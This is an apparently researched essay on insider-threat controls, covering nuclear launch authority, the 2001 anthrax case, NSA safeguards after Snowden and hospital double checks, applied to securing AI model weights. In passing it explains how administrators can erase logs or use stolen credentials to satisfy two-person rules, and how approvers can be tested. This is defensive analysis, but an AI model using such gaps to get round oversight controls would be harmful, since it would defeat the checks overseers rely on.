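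Cheating on a test is much less serious than an unauthorised launch, and the officers still had no launch codes. But the reliability program requires its members to report colleagues whose conduct raises doubts, and dozens of certified officers had failed to do so. Investigators found the cheating by accident, when an inquiry into illegal drugs led them to two officers' phones. The Air Force removed nine commanders and made the tests pass-or-fail, and the head of the missile wing resigned. Changing the scoring was probably the most useful of these steps because it reduced the officers' shared incentive to cheat, which further screening of individuals would not have done.

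### The president's order

All these rules apply to people who guard, maintain or fire the weapons on someone else's authority. The US president can consult advisers before ordering a nuclear strike but does not have to. The president chooses from prepared options and proves their identity to a military command centre with a code from a card. Officers there send a coded message to the crews, who compare it with codes in their own safe. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, states that the president does not need the agreement of the military or Congress.

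Several people take part in a launch, and each could in theory refuse. Military law obliges officers to disobey a clearly unlawful order. At a Senate hearing in 2017, Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led US Strategic Command, testified that this duty covers nuclear orders. Asked what would happen if a commander raised a legal objection and declined to proceed, he said he did not know. The president could keep looking for an officer who would comply. Launch crews have even less basis for refusing. They can verify that an order is authentic, but they are not told why the president wants the strike, so they have almost no way to judge whether it is lawful.

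Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, raised this problem in 1973 while training as a missile launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful, and in particular that it came from a sane president. President Nixon was then deep in the Watergate scandal, but Hering's question applied to any president.

The Air Force took Hering off the course. He said that he was willing to launch but wanted to know what checks existed on the person giving the order. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know this. A board of inquiry recommended his discharge, and by 1975 his military career was over. He later drove trucks for a living. The Air Force had a practical reason for its position, since an enemy might doubt a threat that depended on each launch crew's own judgment. But it removed Hering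 without answering his question, and the reliability program, which exists to screen out people with poor judgment, does not cover presidents.

### For and against sole authority

Sole authority began partly as a safeguard. After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express approval. He and his successors wanted to keep the decision away from generals who might treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. Defenders of the arrangement still argue that requiring a general's consent would give an unelected officer a veto over an elected president.

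Their other main argument is speed. A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can take much less. Once officers have detected the launch and briefed the president, perhaps ten minutes remain to decide whether to fire US land-based missiles before they are destroyed. A second decision-maker might be asleep, out of contact or dead. An enemy who believed that a dispute in Washington could delay retaliation might be more tempted to strike.

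Critics reply that speed matters only when an attack is under way. A president who wants to use nuclear weapons first usually has hours or days to consult others. Even under attack, speed matters less than it seems, because submarines at sea would survive a first strike and could retaliate later.

Critics worry most that the one person who can order a launch may be ill, drunk, enraged or misinformed. In 1974, when Nixon was drinking and close to resigning, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him or the secretary of state before acting on an unusual nuclear order. Schlesinger had no clear legal power to do this. If the story is accurate, officials thought the formal system unsafe enough to improvise a two-person rule, which would have worked only if commanders followed Schlesinger's instruction over the president's order.

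Requiring a second signature on a launch order might not prevent a launch based on a false warning. In November 1979, a training scenario on a US warning computer showed up as a real Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites, found nothing and stood down. Had the error lasted longer, the president and the defense secretary would have seen the same false warning, and both might have approved a launch. An independent sensor is a better safeguard against bad information than a second official reading the same screen.

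### Reform proposals

Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed that Congress act as the second party. Their Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act would bar a president from launching a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. It would not restrict retaliation, which answers the objection that a second party would slow the response to an attack. They introduced the bill in 2016 and have reintroduced it repeatedly, but Congress has not passed it. Opponents say it would weaken promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, and that it may intrude on the president's constitutional role as commander in chief.

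A simpler bill, from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Adam Smith, would declare that the United States will never use nuclear weapons first. Congress has not passed it either. The Biden administration considered such a policy in its 2022 review of nuclear strategy and rejected it as too risky. A declaration would not change the launch procedure, so a president who broke the policy could still send an authentic order.

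In 2018, Richard Betts, a political scientist, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor, proposed requiring the defense secretary to certify that a first-strike order was valid and the attorney general to certify that it was lawful. No administration has adopted the idea. The check would be quick and would give the military no veto, but the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them. It might well stop an impulsive order, because two senior people would have to put their names to it. It would do less against a determined president who had chosen both for their loyalty. The same problem arises when Musk's employees are asked to review a change that Musk wants.

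The nuclear rules were designed to stop subordinates from using weapons without authorisation, and they do not check the person who gives it. An AI company that copied them could prevent any engineer from taking the model weights alone, but its chief executive could still order a dangerous release, and the approvers' only duty would be to confirm that the order was genuine. The company would also have less justification than the government, because sole presidential authority is justified largely by the possibility that a president will have only ten minutes to decide, and no company has to release a model that fast.

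## The 2001 anthrax letters and the limits of screening

Scientists who work with deadly germs can do far more harm than most insiders, but in 2001 the US government checked them much less closely than it checked people who handled nuclear weapons. The Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, let new hires work with dangerous pathogens before their background checks were complete, according to two security reviews described in PBS's *Secret Reports*. The laboratory's personnel lists still included dozens of former employees.

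That autumn, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died: a photo editor, two postal workers, a hospital employee and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. Another 17 fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Fort Detrick laboratory, as the sole sender. Ivins never stood trial because he took a fatal overdose in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him.

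### The dispute over the evidence

The spores in the letters belonged to the Ames strain, which laboratories in several countries held. When scientists grew the spores into colonies, some looked different because they carried mutations. The FBI's contractors developed tests for four of these mutations and looked for them in Ames samples from other laboratories. Investigators concluded that the spores descended from a flask labelled RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and maintained. They then ruled out everyone else with access to the flask after checking their alibis, notebooks and computers. They also pointed to the hours Ivins had spent in the laboratory just before each mailing.

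At the FBI's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed the laboratory work. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source, but some of the mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility. Even if the flask was the source, someone must have grown a new batch from it and purified the spores. The committee thought this could have taken from two or three days to several months, so it is hard to know how much Ivins's laboratory hours prove. The committee took no view on anyone's guilt.

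The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found the genetic tests generally sound. But its report *Anthrax* (2014) criticised the FBI for having no common framework for the tests, so each of four contractors developed them differently. The loose access at Fort Detrick is another difficulty, because investigators could rule out the other people with access only if they knew who all of them were. Some of Ivins's colleagues continued to believe he was innocent.

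The case against Ivins is therefore substantial but circumstantial. The Army gave him access to anthrax without learning of his serious psychiatric history, and that reflects badly on its screening whether or not he sent the letters. However, the claim that better screening would have prevented the attack does depend on his guilt.

### What the Army could have known

In 2009 a federal judge authorised nine experts, most of them psychiatrists, to study Ivins's sealed medical records and draw lessons for preventing future attacks. This Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel concluded in 2011 that Ivins's mental illness would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance, and so from working with anthrax, if anyone had known of it when the Army hired him in 1980.

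Ivins was expected to disclose his psychiatric history on the annual medical forms, but he left it off. He had named a psychiatrist he saw about a year before he was hired, and he signed several waivers that let officials see his medical records. Investigators never interviewed the psychiatrist or read her records, according to CBS News' *Panel*. Ronald Schouten, a psychiatrist on the panel, described other missed clues in a talk that Gustavson summarises in *Risky Business*. On clearance forms, Ivins had put question marks beside items about depression and multiple personality disorder, and nobody asked him why. Nobody read the letters from his therapists because of their "length and illegibility".

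Ivins's therapists knew the most about him. He had a grievance against a sorority, Kappa Kappa Gamma, after one of its members rejected him in college. He drove hundreds of miles to its houses, broke into some of them and was never caught. Schouten said that therapists believed Ivins capable of the anthrax attacks and that he had a hit list. The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) reports that the psychiatrist who treated him in the late 1970s immediately wondered whether he had sent the letters, though she had not seen him for two decades when they arrived. The FBI had suspicions about Ivins as early as 2004 but did not question any of his mental health providers until July 2008.

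Most of his colleagues knew him as a friendly eccentric who juggled at parties, played the keyboard at church and wrote poems for people who were leaving. Many of them saw him deteriorate in his final months at the laboratory, when he once had a black eye from a drunken fall, but they did not report it.

No one responsible for judging Ivins ever had all this information. His therapists had no say in his clearance, and his colleagues could not see his medical history. The background investigators could have collected both kinds of evidence, but they did not use the names and waivers they had. The rules also did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. The Army withdrew his access to the Ames strain only in November 2007, after the FBI raided his house.

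The panel had ties to the FBI. Its chairman, Gregory Saathoff, was a longtime FBI consultant who had proposed the panel himself, and the bureau supplied the case files and paid $38,000 in expenses. Saathoff said that no agency had reviewed or altered the report before it was finished. A commentary in The Hospitalist pointed out that ethical guidelines for psychologists who consult with law enforcement warn against such dual roles because they can bias an opinion. These ties are a good reason to discount the panel's view that the case against Ivins was persuasive, but a weaker reason to doubt its findings about the forms and waivers, which are matters of record.

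### What research on insiders can support

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes another case in which scattered information was the problem. In 2009 Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. He had been defending suicide bombers to colleagues and supervisors for years. The Army kept an officer's detailed files only at the local base and destroyed them when the officer moved on. The evaluations that went with Hasan were all positive, partly because the Army was short of officers and removing one took a lot of work. Two offices of a terrorism task force knew of his emails to a suspected terrorist, but each thought the other was monitoring them.

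The guide also draws a lesson from Ivins's motive. Bunn and Sagan, who wrote it, think he wanted to revive interest in the anthrax threat and in his own vaccine work, and that he did not intend to kill many people. The panel put more weight on revenge against imagined enemies, though it agreed that he wanted to rescue his research. On either account, a check for disloyalty or terrorist contacts would probably have missed him.

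Bunn and Sagan chose their cases because something had gone badly wrong, and did not compare them with organisations that ignored similar warning signs and came to no harm. The cases are good evidence of how warnings get lost, but they cannot show how often a person who shows such signs goes on to do damage.

Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, looked for a sequence that many cases share. Their "critical path" has four parts:

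- **Predisposition:** the person arrives with a vulnerability, such as a psychiatric disorder, a history of breaking rules or risky contacts.
- **Stress:** something adds pressure, such as debt, a bereavement or a bad performance review.
- **Concerning behaviour:** colleagues or managers can see signs of trouble, such as security violations or arguments.
- **Poor organisational response:** managers ignore the problem, investigate it badly or react in a way that makes it worse.

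Risk rises as these factors accumulate, but very few employees experience all four. Shaw and Sellers stress that help from an employer can take someone off the path, while a harsh response can increase the risk. In one study they cite, dismissed employees committed more than 80% of the sabotage of computer systems in critical infrastructure.

Ivins fits the model well. He had a psychiatric history, his vaccine research was in trouble, he visibly declined, and his employer did little about it. But Shaw and Sellers developed the model by looking back at known offenders, so the fit is weak evidence that it would have identified him in advance. They acknowledge that the science of determining security risks "remains in its infancy" and that its power to predict who will do harm is not well established. The panel did not try to derive a profile of a bioterrorist, and none of its members believed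 such a profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

The critical path's developers have since turned it into a risk score. In a pilot study, the average score was 14.8 for people known to be trustworthy, 27.0 for people referred for investigation and 51.7 for known offenders. An offender's file often contains information investigators found after the crime, which could explain part of the gap. A fairer test would score people first and then wait to see who did harm, but that would take years and require very many people.

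Defense Department research on espionage covers more than 200 Americans convicted since the Second World War. All but one seem to have taken their government jobs without any intention of spying. Some said they saw the five years between reinvestigations as an opportunity to misbehave. Like the military's decertification figures, these cases support evaluating people after hiring, although they include only spies who were caught. Ivins was unusual in that much of the worrying evidence predated his job, so a competent initial check might well have kept him out.

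### Why most people flagged are harmless

The guide by Bunn and Sagan cites a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the insiders had worried supervisors or coworkers before they acted. To judge how well such behaviour predicts sabotage, a manager needs to know what share of the employees who show it become saboteurs. That share is far lower than 97% if many loyal employees also argue with colleagues or turn up late.

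To see how large the difference can be, suppose an organisation has 10,000 staff, of whom 10 will do serious harm. This is the one-in-a-thousand rate used earlier to calculate the value of a second person. The organisation has a test that catches nine of the 10 but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Will do harm | Will not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 9 | about 500 | about 509 |
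| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,490 | about 9,491 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only nine of the 509 people flagged are real threats, or about 1.8%. In general, if b is the share of staff who will do harm, s the share of those people whom the test catches and f the share of harmless people it wrongly flags, then:

P(will do harm, given a flag) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

When b is very small, most flags are false alarms, even if the test is good. The espionage figures imply a much lower b than the one in the example. Over 20 million Americans have held security clearances since the Second World War, so the 200 or so convicted spies amount to about one in 100,000. At that rate, only one in 5,600 people flagged by the same test would be a spy.

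The test in the example is still informative. A flagged person is about 18 times as likely to do harm as the average employee, and someone who passes is about a tenth as likely. But a flag cannot justify firing anyone. If the organisation dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose about 500 harmless people to remove nine dangerous ones, and the dismissals might create a few new saboteurs.

A second check on the people flagged would help a lot. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would leave about 33 people, of whom eight, or roughly one in four, would be real threats. However, the organisation would miss two of the 10 threats instead of one. Independence is also difficult to achieve. If both checks use the same medical form, an employee who lies on it may pass both, and one with an innocent but odd history may fail both.

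No test for insiders has been shown to be as accurate as the one in this example. The anthrax investigation also showed how convincing a false alarm can look. Before the FBI focused on Ivins, it spent months investigating Steven Hatfill, another former Fort Detrick scientist. Hatfill had had access to the Ames strain at work, seemed to know how to spread anthrax by mail and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats it. All of this had innocent explanations. People in biodefence often devised attack scenarios for training, and Hatfill had a persistent infection. The Justice Department eventually excluded him as a suspect, and he received a settlement worth $4.6 million after suing over leaks about him.

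### Should scientists face nuclear-style screening?

The most obvious objection to stricter screening is that it treats many harmless people unfairly. About a quarter of adults experience clinical levels of anxiety or depression at some point. Counting any such history against employees would flag about 2,500 of the 10,000 staff in the example, nearly all of them harmless.

Screening can also discourage people from seeking treatment. The panel recommended that anyone who wants to get or keep a clearance be required to sign a medical waiver like the ones Ivins signed. A waiver helps only if investigators read the records, and it gives employees a reason to avoid treatment that would create them. Only about five people in 100,000 lose or fail to get a clearance solely because of a psychological issue, but employees who fear for their jobs may not know that. The panel believed that Ivins was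 planning a mass shooting in July 2008 and that only his involuntary psychiatric commitment prevented it. If he had avoided therapists to protect his career, he might not have been committed.

Finally, screening may drive good people away. Many scientists who study dangerous germs could switch to a less regulated subject, which a missile officer cannot easily do. The National Academies devoted a chapter of a report on pathogen research to personnel screening because the prospect of new measures had caused so much anxiety about attracting and keeping good researchers.

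In 2009, the year after the FBI publicly identified Ivins, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity considered whether everyone who worked with the most regulated pathogens should join a national personnel reliability program like those for nuclear weapons. The board, which advises the US government on biological research that could be misused, recommended against it. It thought the burden on research wasn't justified when there was so little evidence that the program would stop an insider. It preferred to build on the FBI's existing background checks and encourage laboratories to take more responsibility for their staff. Those checks look for things like serious criminal convictions and involuntary commitments, so they are not designed to find someone like Ivins, whose burglaries went undetected and who was committed only weeks before his death.

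Derrin Culp disagreed in *Lessons not learned*, arguing that microbiologists should not be exempt from the scrutiny that nuclear weapons scientists face, since an insider was behind the country's most notorious biosecurity breach. Culp is right that the potential harm is comparable. But the board was right about the evidence, because even the nuclear programs' long record of removals doesn't show how many dangerous people they miss.

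The government ended up between the two positions. In 2010 President Obama ordered agencies to identify the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and in 2012 new rules placed anthrax, the Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and several others in a top category called Tier 1. A laboratory that holds a Tier 1 agent must assess each person's suitability before granting access and regularly afterwards. It must also have procedures for staff to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. The rules leave much of the method to the laboratory, so the quality of the assessments probably varies. Whether the assessments work is very hard to tell, because attacks like the anthrax letters are so rare that a decade without one would be likely with or without them.

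### Screening AI researchers

The Tier 1 approach is a better model for an AI company than screening everyone equally hard. Suppose only 200 of the 10,000 employees can copy model weights or alter a training run. Testing just those 200 would produce about 10 false alarms instead of 500. The odds that any one flagged person is dangerous would not improve, but 10 cases are few enough for the company to investigate carefully and discreetly.

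An AI company also has less information than the Army had about Ivins. It usually cannot see a clearance file, and US disability law generally prevents employers from asking about psychiatric history before making a job offer. That leaves references, criminal records and what colleagues notice. The Ivins and Hasan cases suggest that the company would gain most by making one small team responsible for collecting and following up reports from managers, security staff and coworkers. As with the Energy Department's provisional removals, a report should usually lead to help or a temporary change of duties, so that people are also willing to report themselves.

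Warning signs are harder to identify in AI than in most fields. Disgruntlement is a standard sign in insider research, but an AI researcher who is angry at their employer may simply think it is taking reckless risks. A company that treated such criticism as disloyalty would flag some of its most conscientious staff and teach the rest to keep quiet. But it also has to consider that a sincere critic could be dangerous. If Bunn and Sagan are right about Ivins, he was an expert who thought the public took a threat too lightly and decided to demonstrate it. An AI researcher might leak or sabotage a model for the same reason. Stated opinions will rarely distinguish dangerous critics from harmless ones, so the company should look at conduct, such as an attempt to copy files the researcher doesn't need for work.

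Even the very good test in the example misses one in 10 dangerous employees. That person keeps their access and has a clean result to reassure colleagues, so the company also has to limit what employees can do alone, even those who have passed every check.

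## The NSA's two-person rule after Snowden

Edward Snowden had also passed his security checks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, gave him access to its secret networks as a contractor in Hawaii. The investigation for his first top secret clearance found only one piece of unfavourable information, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). In June 2013 newspapers began publishing NSA documents he had copied. General Keith Alexander, the agency's director, quickly promised a two-person rule for the staff who run its computers, and auditors later checked how much of it the NSA had implemented.

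### Why an administrator can act alone

A system administrator installs software, opens and closes accounts, repairs faults and restores lost files. On many networks, the administrator can therefore open or copy almost anything other people have stored, and give anyone permission to do the same. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this difficulty with O'Hara.

Administrators often manage the logs as well, so one who copies a file may be able to delete the record of it or turn off logging beforehand. To prevent this, an organisation can send each log entry straight to a separate machine run by different people.

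Alexander told Congress that Snowden was one of about 1,000 NSA administrators, most of them contractors, with this kind of access in some parts of the network (The Washington Times, 2013). Snowden was responsible for a site that staff used to share documents, which let him move files freely (Defense Daily, *Gen. Alexander Vows New Security Measures In Wake Of Snowden Affair*). His copying therefore looked much like his ordinary work. By the government's count, he took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013, and Alexander said it had raised no red flags.

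The committee says Snowden also obtained colleagues' credentials by misleading them, which he has denied. If the committee is right, this matters for any two-person rule enforced by software. Software can only check that two accounts have approved a request, so someone who can log in as a colleague can supply both approvals.

### Harmful insider or whistleblower

Snowden's supporters call him a whistleblower because his documents revealed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise this, and Congress voted to end it. The committee replies that most of the documents concerned military and intelligence programmes unrelated to privacy, and that it found no evidence he had taken his concerns to any oversight official. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With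 Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) describes how Snowden and other critics rejected the committee's conclusions. The committee had not interviewed Snowden or his coworkers, to avoid interfering with a future prosecution. This weakens its claims about his motives more than its claims about what the files contained.

A two-person rule restricts people whatever their motive. Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) objected that the agency was making the next disclosure harder when it should have collected less information about the public. An AI company can avoid much of this conflict between security and whistleblowing by choosing carefully what the rule covers. An employee who wants to show a regulator that the company hid a failed safety test needs the test results, not the model weights. Requiring a second person before anyone copies the weights therefore hardly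 hinders whistleblowers, whereas requiring one before anyone opens a safety report would help a company bury the report.

### What the agency announced

Alexander first described a rule requiring two people "with comparable levels of authority and experience" to be present before anyone reached highly sensitive data, even for maintenance, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*. This resembles the Air Force's requirement that each member of a pair be able to recognise when the other does something wrong. Alexander later said that the rule was in force for administrators and that server rooms were locked and could be entered only by two-person teams. But the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix, which would take time, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*.

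In August 2013 Alexander said the NSA was cutting its system administrators by about 90% and automating much of their work, according to a news report reposted by Equipo Nizkor as *NSA to cut system administrators by 90 percent to limit data access* (2013). In *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2013) doubted that anyone could automate 90% of an administrator's job. He did agree with the aim, arguing in *Protecting Against Leakers* that the best defence is to need fewer trusted people. He also warned there that two-person control can double staff costs.

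The NSA's promise to cut its administrators by 90% made its promise of a two-person rule harder to keep. The cut would leave 100 of the 1,000 administrators, or 50 pairs, and each pair would have 300 of the 15,000 sites to look after. Unless automation removed nearly all the site visits, the agency would have had to give up some of the cut or make exceptions to the rule.

### What the auditors found

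The two promises became part of a programme of 40 measures called Secure the Net. In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. Congress asked for an audit, which the Defense Department's inspector general finished in August 2016. The government released a redacted version in June 2017 after a freedom of information request, as Government Executive (2017) reported.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) covers seven of the measures. Several concern "privileged users", a group that includes the administrators and has much more access than ordinary staff.

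| Measure | Auditors' finding |
| --- | --- |
| Sort administrators into tiers with different levels of access | Done |
| Count administrators and remove access they do not need | Done |
| Require two people to enter data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require administrators to prove their identity in two ways | Partly done |
| Monitor what privileged users do | Not effectively done |
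| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effectively done |
| Reduce the number of people who may move data on removable media | Not effectively done |

The auditors chose the measures they thought carried the most risk and did not pick their four sites at random, so the programme as a whole may have gone better than the table suggests.

The auditors read the procedures and logs, interviewed managers and tried the equipment. Staff followed consistent procedures for authorising entry to the rooms, but the auditors found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment inside at three of the four sites: NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and a laboratory at North Carolina State University. The agency had no guidance on managing keys and did not supervise people and equipment in the rooms closely enough. Requiring two people to enter together achieves little if they can then separate in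 a room with unlocked racks.

The measure was also narrower than Alexander's announcement. He had said that an administrator would need a colleague present to access or move important information, but this measure governed entry to rooms, so it did not apply to an administrator copying files from a desk elsewhere. Another of the 40 measures may have covered that, but the government blacked out most of the list.

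The NSA's attempt to reduce the number of privileged users went worst. In June 2013 it reported a total to the Director of National Intelligence, using a figure from a hand-kept spreadsheet that it could no longer produce when the auditors asked. That summer it withdrew privileged access from some users and made them reapply. This gave the agency its first reliable count, which it presented as a reduction. The number then rose steadily until at least May 2016. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the agency had cut the number of administrators, but the government redacted all the totals, so outsiders cannot tell how close it came to a 90% cut.

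The NSA also tried to reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media. Its list of those people had become corrupted in the months before the leak, so it had only an unsupported estimate of the old total. In early 2014 it required everyone to apply for permission, received fewer requests than that estimate, and declared the measure complete. The number of approved people then grew over the next year.

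The NSA's deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks. The NSA asked them to change the sentence reporting this, saying that urgency had forced it to react before it could plan, and called its progress "a good news story". The Department of Defense Inspector General accepted that the agency had reduced some risks but kept the sentence. Acting before planning is defensible in the first months after a leak, but urgency does not explain why the agency told Congress that unfinished measures were complete, or why staff wrote some of the internal reports on a measure only after declaring it finished.

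A second audit, *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), made 10 recommendations, counting lettered parts separately. When the inspector general issued the audit, the agency had not agreed to take satisfactory action on eight of them. One was to find a way to monitor devices on which nobody was tracking users' activity.

Defense One (2019) reported that the NSA's inspector general still found data centres without proper two-person controls that year. Christopher Burgess, a former CIA officer, describes a later report from the same office that repeats the finding in nearly the same words. The office may have repeated it without reinspecting every site, but it evidently did not consider the problem solved.

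The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) describes another staffing problem, involving a tool that automatically chooses which collection sites to use against a target. Two people were supposed to validate the tool's rules, but the agency did not have enough staff to do this consistently.

### Three later leaks

Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, took secret papers and digital files home for about two decades. The FBI arrested him in August 2016, three years after Alexander's announcement, and found roughly 50 terabytes of data at his home. Prosecutors never showed that he had given any of it to anyone. A two-person rule might have stopped him from copying files onto a drive if it covered his job and the second person asked why he needed them. It would not have stopped him from walking out with printed pages, which exit searches are meant to catch.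 According to the 2017 audit, the NSA carried out fewer random inspections at its doors after it began a later security programme.

Reality Winner, a contract linguist for the NSA in Georgia, printed a report about Russian hacking in May 2017 and mailed it to The Intercept. Winner was not an administrator, so the rule for administrators would not have applied, however well it was enforced. The agency could have required a second approval for every printout, but analysts print constantly, and their colleagues would soon have approved requests without reading them. Logs helped identify Winner. They showed that six people had printed the report, and only Winner's work computer had been used for email contact with The Intercept. The FBI arrested Winner within days of learning of the leak, but The Intercept already had the document.

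A two-person rule might well have prevented the leak by Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. Teixeira shared secret documents with an online chat group for months before the FBI arrested him in April 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that members of the night shift could be alone for hours and that nobody controlled what they printed. Forbidding lone access and requiring a second person to approve printing would have made the leak much harder.

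But colleagues had seen Teixeira reading intelligence unrelated to his job, and once saw him taking notes on it. Supervisors told him to stop, but some of those who knew deliberately kept the full story from security officials. A second person helps only if they are willing to intervene, as the cheating at Malmstrom also showed.

### What current guidance requires

US policy since Snowden has relied more on watching people than on requiring a second person's approval. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains 26 minimum standards for agencies that handle classified information. The standards cover training, records and privacy, and require agencies to monitor users on classified networks with tools that can record keystrokes, capture screens and keep copies of files. None of the 26 requires a second person to approve an administrator's actions, though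 an agency can add such a rule.

Monitoring is suited to slow leaks. Snowden copied files for about nine months and Martin for much longer, so there were many chances for a good alert to expose them. A single copy is enough to steal model weights, so a company also needs an approval step before anyone can copy them.

The guide does address administrators who control their own records. It recommends extra monitoring of privileged users and advises against sharing the details of the monitoring plan with information technology staff, who install the monitoring software but also include the highest concentration of privileged users. Its list of events to record includes changes to the logging rules and attempts to turn logging off. Some agencies also have supervisors, peers or outsiders review the monitoring analysts' work. The guide tells agencies to protect employees who report wrongdoing to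 someone legally entitled to hear it, so that employees still have a lawful way to report it when other controls block a leak.

### What an auditor of an AI company should count

An AI company can announce a two-person rule as easily as the NSA did. To check whether the rule is enforced, an auditor should start by measuring standing access, which is the number of people who can copy the weights, alter a training run or edit the live system prompt at any time without asking. The count should include anyone who can grant these permissions, and the accounts that software uses. It should come from the access systems themselves, because a manager's spreadsheet may be wrong or missing. The auditor should then compare the count with the number the work requires and repeat it a few months later, because a single count taken just after a purge would have made the NSA look successful.

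The auditor should next count exceptions, meaning people, machines and kinds of request that the rule doesn't cover. A company might truthfully report that a second person approved 100% of requests for the weights, even though an exempt account had copied the weights without making a request. Each exception should have a named owner, a reason and an expiry date.

The auditor should count emergency overrides separately because some are legitimate, as the Air Force recognised for its two-person teams. For each one, the auditor should record why staff used it and how soon somebody else reviewed it. A rising number suggests that people are using overrides for convenience. If there were none for several years, the auditor should test whether the override works and whether staff have found another way to get access.

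The last number is how many requests the approvers refused. If they have accepted all 5,000, either every request was sound or nobody was really checking. The auditor can find out which by planting requests that an attentive approver should reject. Approvers who wrongly accept one bad request in ten, as in the earlier calculation, would still have a 12% chance of refusing all 20 planted requests (0.9^20), so a perfect score on 20 would be weak reassurance. With 29 planted requests, the chance falls below 5%. The tests should be unannounced and spread over months, because approvers who expect one will probably read more carefully than usual.

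## Hospital double checks and AI as the second checker

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. Hospitals have tested whether a second person catches mistakes by planting errors, the same kind of test proposed for AI approvers, and researchers have also watched nurses do these checks on real wards. These studies can show how often a second person catches a mistake, which the nuclear programs' removal figures and the NSA audits could not.

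### Independent and primed checks

In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer alone before comparing it with the first nurse's. Suppose a doctor orders 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The second nurse reads the order, looks up the weight and arrives at 180 milligrams. In a primed check, the first nurse shares some of the answer beforehand. If that nurse has misread the weight as 21 kilograms and asks, "21 times 15 is 315, right?", a busy colleague may well agree because the arithmetic is correct.

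*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study, published in 2021, of how often nurses do each kind of double check. Johanna Westbrook, a patient safety researcher at Macquarie University in Australia, and her colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children on nine wards of a Sydney hospital. The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses double-checked about 94% of them, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. Vague rules don't explain the low rate, because the hospital's policy described independence at length and included a flow chart.

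Where the hospital required a double check, errors were about as common when nurses did one (72 per 100 doses) as when they didn't (71). Those rates are high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After they adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and wards, double checks were associated with 11% lower odds of an error, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study can't rule out a modest benefit from primed checks, and it provides almost no evidence about independent ones because nurses rarely did them.

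The results were better where checking was optional. Nurses asked for a second check on 416 of 1,577 such doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. Only seven of those checks were independent. A primed check may be useful when a nurse asks for it because something seems doubtful. However, nurses who ask may be more careful in ways the researchers could not measure.

### Results from trials

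*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020), a systematic review, covered 13 studies, only three of good quality. One of the three linked double checking to fewer errors, another found no significant link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that two checkers were better than one.

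The good study that found no significant link was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. A third of the pairs who had to double-check noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of the others. The apparent benefit was large, but the study was small and the two groups handled different drugs.

Westbrook's group has since run a larger trial, published in 2026, with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The researchers planted errors among 1,160 simulated doses and had the nurses work both alone and in pairs that checked independently.

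| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught by an independent pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Independent checking clearly helped the experienced nurses. The drop among the early-career nurses could easily be chance, but they showed no sign of benefiting.

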